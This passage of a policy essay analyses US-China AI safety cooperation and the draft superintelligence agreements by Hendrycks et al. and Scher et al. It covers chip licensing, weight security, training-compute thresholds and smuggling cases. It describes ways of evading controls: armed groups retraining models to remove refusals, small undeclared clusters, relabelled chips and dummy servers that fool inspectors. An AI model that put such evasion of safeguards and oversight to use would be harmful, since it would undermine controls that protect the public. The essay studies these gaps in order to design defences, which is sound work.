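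The governments also disagree about model copying. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. American companies that believe the accusation will hesitate to tell Chinese officials how their monitoring works, because that information could help firms copy models without being detected.

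Some groups work for a government. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking both on the orders of China's security services and on their own initiative. If Anthropic was right that China sponsored GTG-1002, an American warning to China about the group would have revealed to its sponsor what investigators knew. The United States has also given weapons to armed groups, such as the contras. In the assurance game, a government that expects a group to attack only its rival loses little from the attack and may even gain. The shared interest is therefore strongest for groups that threaten both countries and for weapons, such as a contagious virus, that nobody can aim at one country.

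### What a real protocol would contain

Bessent's May announcement did not specify what the protocol would contain. A useful protocol would need at least four parts, drawn from Chan's proposals and what is known about how attackers get models.

| Part | What each government would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Threat reports | Tell the other when a company catches someone using AI to prepare a serious attack | The governments disagree about who is a terrorist |
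| Release tests | Require tests for dangerous abilities and for how easily users can remove safeguards | Test questions about weapons are themselves sensitive |
| Weight security | Require developers to protect the weights of dangerous unpublished models | Neither side will reveal its defences to the other |
| Notice of thefts | Warn the other when someone steals such a model | The victim may suspect the government it has to warn |

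Sharing threat reports would help because someone banned by one company can open an account with a company in the other country. But the two governments seriously disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorist lists, while China still treats it as a terrorist organisation. American officials would reasonably fear that China might use the reports to pursue dissidents. The two sides could limit reports to conduct both condemn, such as attempts to make a nerve agent or attack a hospital, and leave out names unless police make a separate request.

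The governments could compare the methods and pass marks of their release tests without exchanging the questions. Bessent's plan to share testing practices before release was a start. The tests would matter most for open-weight models, since a developer can correct a hosted model later. Securing the weights of closed models would prevent an armed group from obtaining one months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. Each government could set its own security standard and have its own inspectors check compliance, which would reveal less to the other government than mutual inspection but also give it less proof.

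The simplest addition to the channel the leaders have already agreed to would be notice of stolen models. In November an investor, Stephen Wu, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The governments could settle this in a sentence. If the evidence pointed to the other government, the victim would probably stay silent or accuse it publicly. If it pointed to a criminal gang, the victim would need to tell the other government what the model could do and which safeguards it lacked, so that the other country's hospitals and banks could prepare before the gang used the model or sold copies.

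## Draft agreements on superintelligence: controlling chips and model weights

The American and Chinese governments have not published any rule about who may have the chips and models that an armed group would need. Two proposals from 2025 are much more specific. Both are mainly about superintelligence, but they are also relevant to terrorists because they would impose controls on computer chips and model weights that do not require terrorists' consent.

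### Deterring governments, denying terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats governments and terrorists as separate problems. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one government seems close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project because they fear domination or an AI that nobody controls. The rivals could start with spying, then corrupt the training process, attack the data centre's cooling or power supply through computer networks, and finally bomb it. A government that expects this has reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say they are describing the situation, not recommending attacks.

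This kind of deterrence needs a large, visible target. A leading AI project needs a huge data centre, and building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual. A terrorist group that downloads a model has no comparable facility to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider "rogue actors" less predictable than major powers, and expect AI to make attacks harder to trace. In the repeated game, such a group has a high P and a low q, so threats do little to deter it. The researchers conclude that governments should limit rogue actors' capabilities because they cannot reliably change those actors' intentions.

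Their term covers both small pariah states and terrorists, which seems too broad. North Korea has a capital, an army and a ruling family that wants to survive, and its enemies have deterred it from invading the South again since 1953.

Governments could also rely on better defences, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that these would be ready in time. Power and water companies often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because their systems have to keep running, and a new virus can spread before anyone has a vaccine. They see denying armed groups access to chips and model weights as a way to gain time to strengthen defences.

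### Chips, weights and customers

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and authorities would have to know about every later resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. Officials would check that broken chips were disposed of, so that nobody could secretly repair and sell them.

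A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to travel between it and several known points. It could shut down if it crossed the wrong border or did not receive regular permission to keep running. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had built optional location software of this kind. Customers may not accept such software. Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in one of its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling without ending it.

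Their second measure, information security, protects the weights of unpublished models. They want it to be strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle. This includes giving fewer staff access, checking applicants' backgrounds more thoroughly and getting warnings from intelligence agencies. They do not try to stop the best foreign intelligence services, because that could take years of intense effort and strict vetting would drive away Chinese nationals, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

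Slowing data transfers is a promising defence because the weights of leading models are large files. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most capable models' weights. At ten megabits per second rather than a gigabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes more than nine days, which gives security staff much longer to notice.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that theft by a rival power would be less dangerous than publication, because terrorists could get a published model. But a state that steals a model may not keep it safe. Khan's network, for example, sold technology based on centrifuge designs that he had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. If governments accept that rival states will steal weights, the security of those weights depends on whichever state guards its stolen copy least carefully.

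The third measure is safeguards for hosted models, such as trained refusals, filters and identity checks. For example, a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous new customer could not. Hendrycks and colleagues think good practice changes too quickly for a licensing system. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm, and would have the government test the safeguards.

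None of this affects a model that people can download, so they also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Open-weight models may already have those skills, because OpenAI's o3 outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions in 2025 and open-weight models lag the best closed models by only months. Governments would probably have to set the limit at a higher ability, such as guiding someone through the laboratory work.

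### Who could own chips under the draft agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armies want the hacking abilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that would be verified and backed by force. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. Their draft would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, potentially for decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

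The United States and China would lead the coalition. Under Article I, only member states could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Companies in those states could keep their chips, but any sizeable cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. The draft limits training by counting the arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

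| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Medium | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Large | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs of a size that companies have already reached. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

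Inspectors would watch the declared facilities with cameras and measure their power and network use. They could also rerun a job to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. It would also protect informers and their families and offer them asylum.

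Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips to states outside the agreement and to entities outside a member state. An armed group's front company in a non-member country would therefore normally be denied chips. If the company were in a member state, that state's government would have to police it, as it must police private traffickers under Resolution 1540. This works badly where the government has lost control of territory. If Yemen joined, its recognised government could not inspect a cluster in Houthi-held territory.

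Members can refuse to sell chips to a non-member without its consent, but using force against it is harder to justify legally. Article XII would let members sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of any "State or other actor" that is developing superintelligence or about to start. It bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which it says may require pre-emptive action. Members would agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression, but non-members would keep their right to object. Many lawyers would also doubt that a training run is an armed attack, or even a sign of an imminent one.

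Article XII would not apply to most attacks by armed groups, since it only allows action against work on superintelligence. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a gang would become a target if it trained a very large model, but not if it attacked hospitals with a downloaded one.

### The largest cluster that nobody has to declare

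Article V requires each government to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of exactly 16 is therefore the largest that can stay undeclared. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use low-precision arithmetic and reach half their theoretical speed. Each then does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and all 16 together do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time needed to reach the point where inspectors must approve a run is

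10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The ban starts at a hundred times as many operations, which would take the same cluster about two years. To train a large model in secret, a group would have to run half a million dollars' worth of chips for that long without interruption or detection. Scher and colleagues consider this impractical, and it would be for nearly every armed group.

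Larger clusters are much faster but also easier to find:

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | When the draft's authors expect registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A data centre with 100,000 chips is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a small city. A cluster of 100 might fit in an office building, so the authorities would need sales records, informers and undercover purchases to find it. Article V gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster above the threshold, but the appendix says they are not expected to register the smallest ones until the second year. This delay matters more for controlling armed groups than for controlling governments, because an armed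 group is more likely to have 50 chips than 50,000.

An armed group is also unlikely to train a large model. It would more probably retrain an existing one slightly, to remove refusals or add knowledge about a target. A retraining run of 10²⁰ operations would take 16 H100s less than two hours, and nobody would have to report it.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The best argument for controlling chips is that so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor this chain fairly easily, although China is building its own supply chain.

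The record of American export controls is less encouraging. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues put the total so far at 100,000 to 1 million H100s, without giving a source. The width of these ranges is itself a bad sign for a system that would depend on knowing where the chips are.

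Court cases show how smugglers get past checks. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. They alleged that the group used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Dummy servers might fool a camera or a visitor, but a chip that reports its own location would be harder to fake.

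The known buyers are mostly Chinese companies, and no public case seems to involve an armed group. But the controls would have to be much stricter to stop an armed group than to slow a national AI programme. If 140,000 chips reached China and 1 per cent leaked onward, the loss of 1,400 chips would make almost no difference to China, but they would be enough for 87 clusters of 16.

The United States has also not controlled chips as strictly as enriched uranium. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The November 2026 rule then tightened controls.

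The November rule addresses a gap by covering chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Export controls were developed for goods that cross borders, but a customer who rents chips over the internet never takes possession of them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained AI models on about 300 rented servers there, and planned to take the results home. A rule on renting could stop this if the data centre checked its customers' identity and ownership.

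It would do much less about terrorists, because it is aimed at Chinese companies. An armed group could rent chips through a front company registered elsewhere, and it would not need many. At $3 an hour per chip, the 7.3-day run on 16 H100s would cost about $8,400. The identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for all foreign cloud customers would be more useful against armed groups, especially if providers also looked for customers running models without safeguards.

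The draft agreement would let people in non-member states keep renting chips in member states, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban these rentals. But the inspectors would be looking for large training runs, not for customers who use a finished model to plan an attack. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what people do with existing models.

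### Cheaper training and models already in circulation

Even perfect control of chips would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Today an undeclared cluster of 16 H100 chips would need two years to do 10²⁴ operations. If the trend continued, the same cluster could train an equally capable model, which the agreement was meant to prevent, in about eight months after one year of progress, 81 days after two years, 27 days after three and nine days after four.

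To stop this, Article VIII would restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and punish those who broke the rules. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to track. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and one good idea published anonymously could lower the cost of training for everyone.

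Models that are already public are harder for both proposals to control. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using them, and ban only extensive retraining. An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s would have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would not fit, because it would need 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. The limit on undeclared clusters would therefore make it harder to run the largest open-weight models privately, but not those with a trillion weights or fewer.

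According to the draft, controls on training would be enough only if no existing model could already cause a catastrophe. If one could, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Its 2025 assessment was that AIs trained with around 10²² operations seemed harmless and that existing models were not obviously able to speed up work on superintelligence. That assessment concerned superintelligence, but an armed group can do serious damage with much less capable AI, as Kimi K3's one complete attack on a simulated network suggests.

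An agreement on chips could still stop the best freely available model from improving. If the coalition had frozen training before Kimi K3, attackers today would have only weaker models to download. The agreement would protect potential victims of armed groups better the earlier it took effect. The same is true of Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed ban on publishing certain weights, which requires far less administration and might be easier to agree on.

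### Two governments with a veto

Both proposals would give a few powerful governments more control over everyone else's computing, and the draft agreement would go further. Its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system, and together they could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. The technical body would have to give both countries all the information it received. A country that left the agreement would have to remove or disable its clusters. Pakistan's warning about safety measures that deny countries technology applies to this design.

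A government that uses the system to track AI researchers and decide which computing jobs are acceptable could also misuse those powers against domestic critics, and might call them terrorists.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule than their agreement is. They expect that a private company would build the first superintelligence, which might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. The agreement would prevent this and allow time to set up better institutions. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and carry out surveillance, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control could limit abuse. They keep the council small so it can act quickly.

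The reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. It is much weaker for someone who doubts that, because it would mean creating new powers to prevent a danger that may never arise. The reply also doesn't explain why the council should have only two members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It has nearly the same limits on chips and training but would give more states a say in decisions. Every member would have one vote in a general conference. A council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, would decide most matters by majority.

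The difference is clearest when a member suspects another of hiding chips. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the whole council must agree to a short-notice inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the other draft, a majority of the 15 could order one. The United States and China would be less willing to join under that rule, and the agreement would achieve little without them. A reasonable compromise would be to let both keep a veto over amendments but not over inspections. Smaller countries would then have some assurance that the two countries with the most chips were also obeying the rules.
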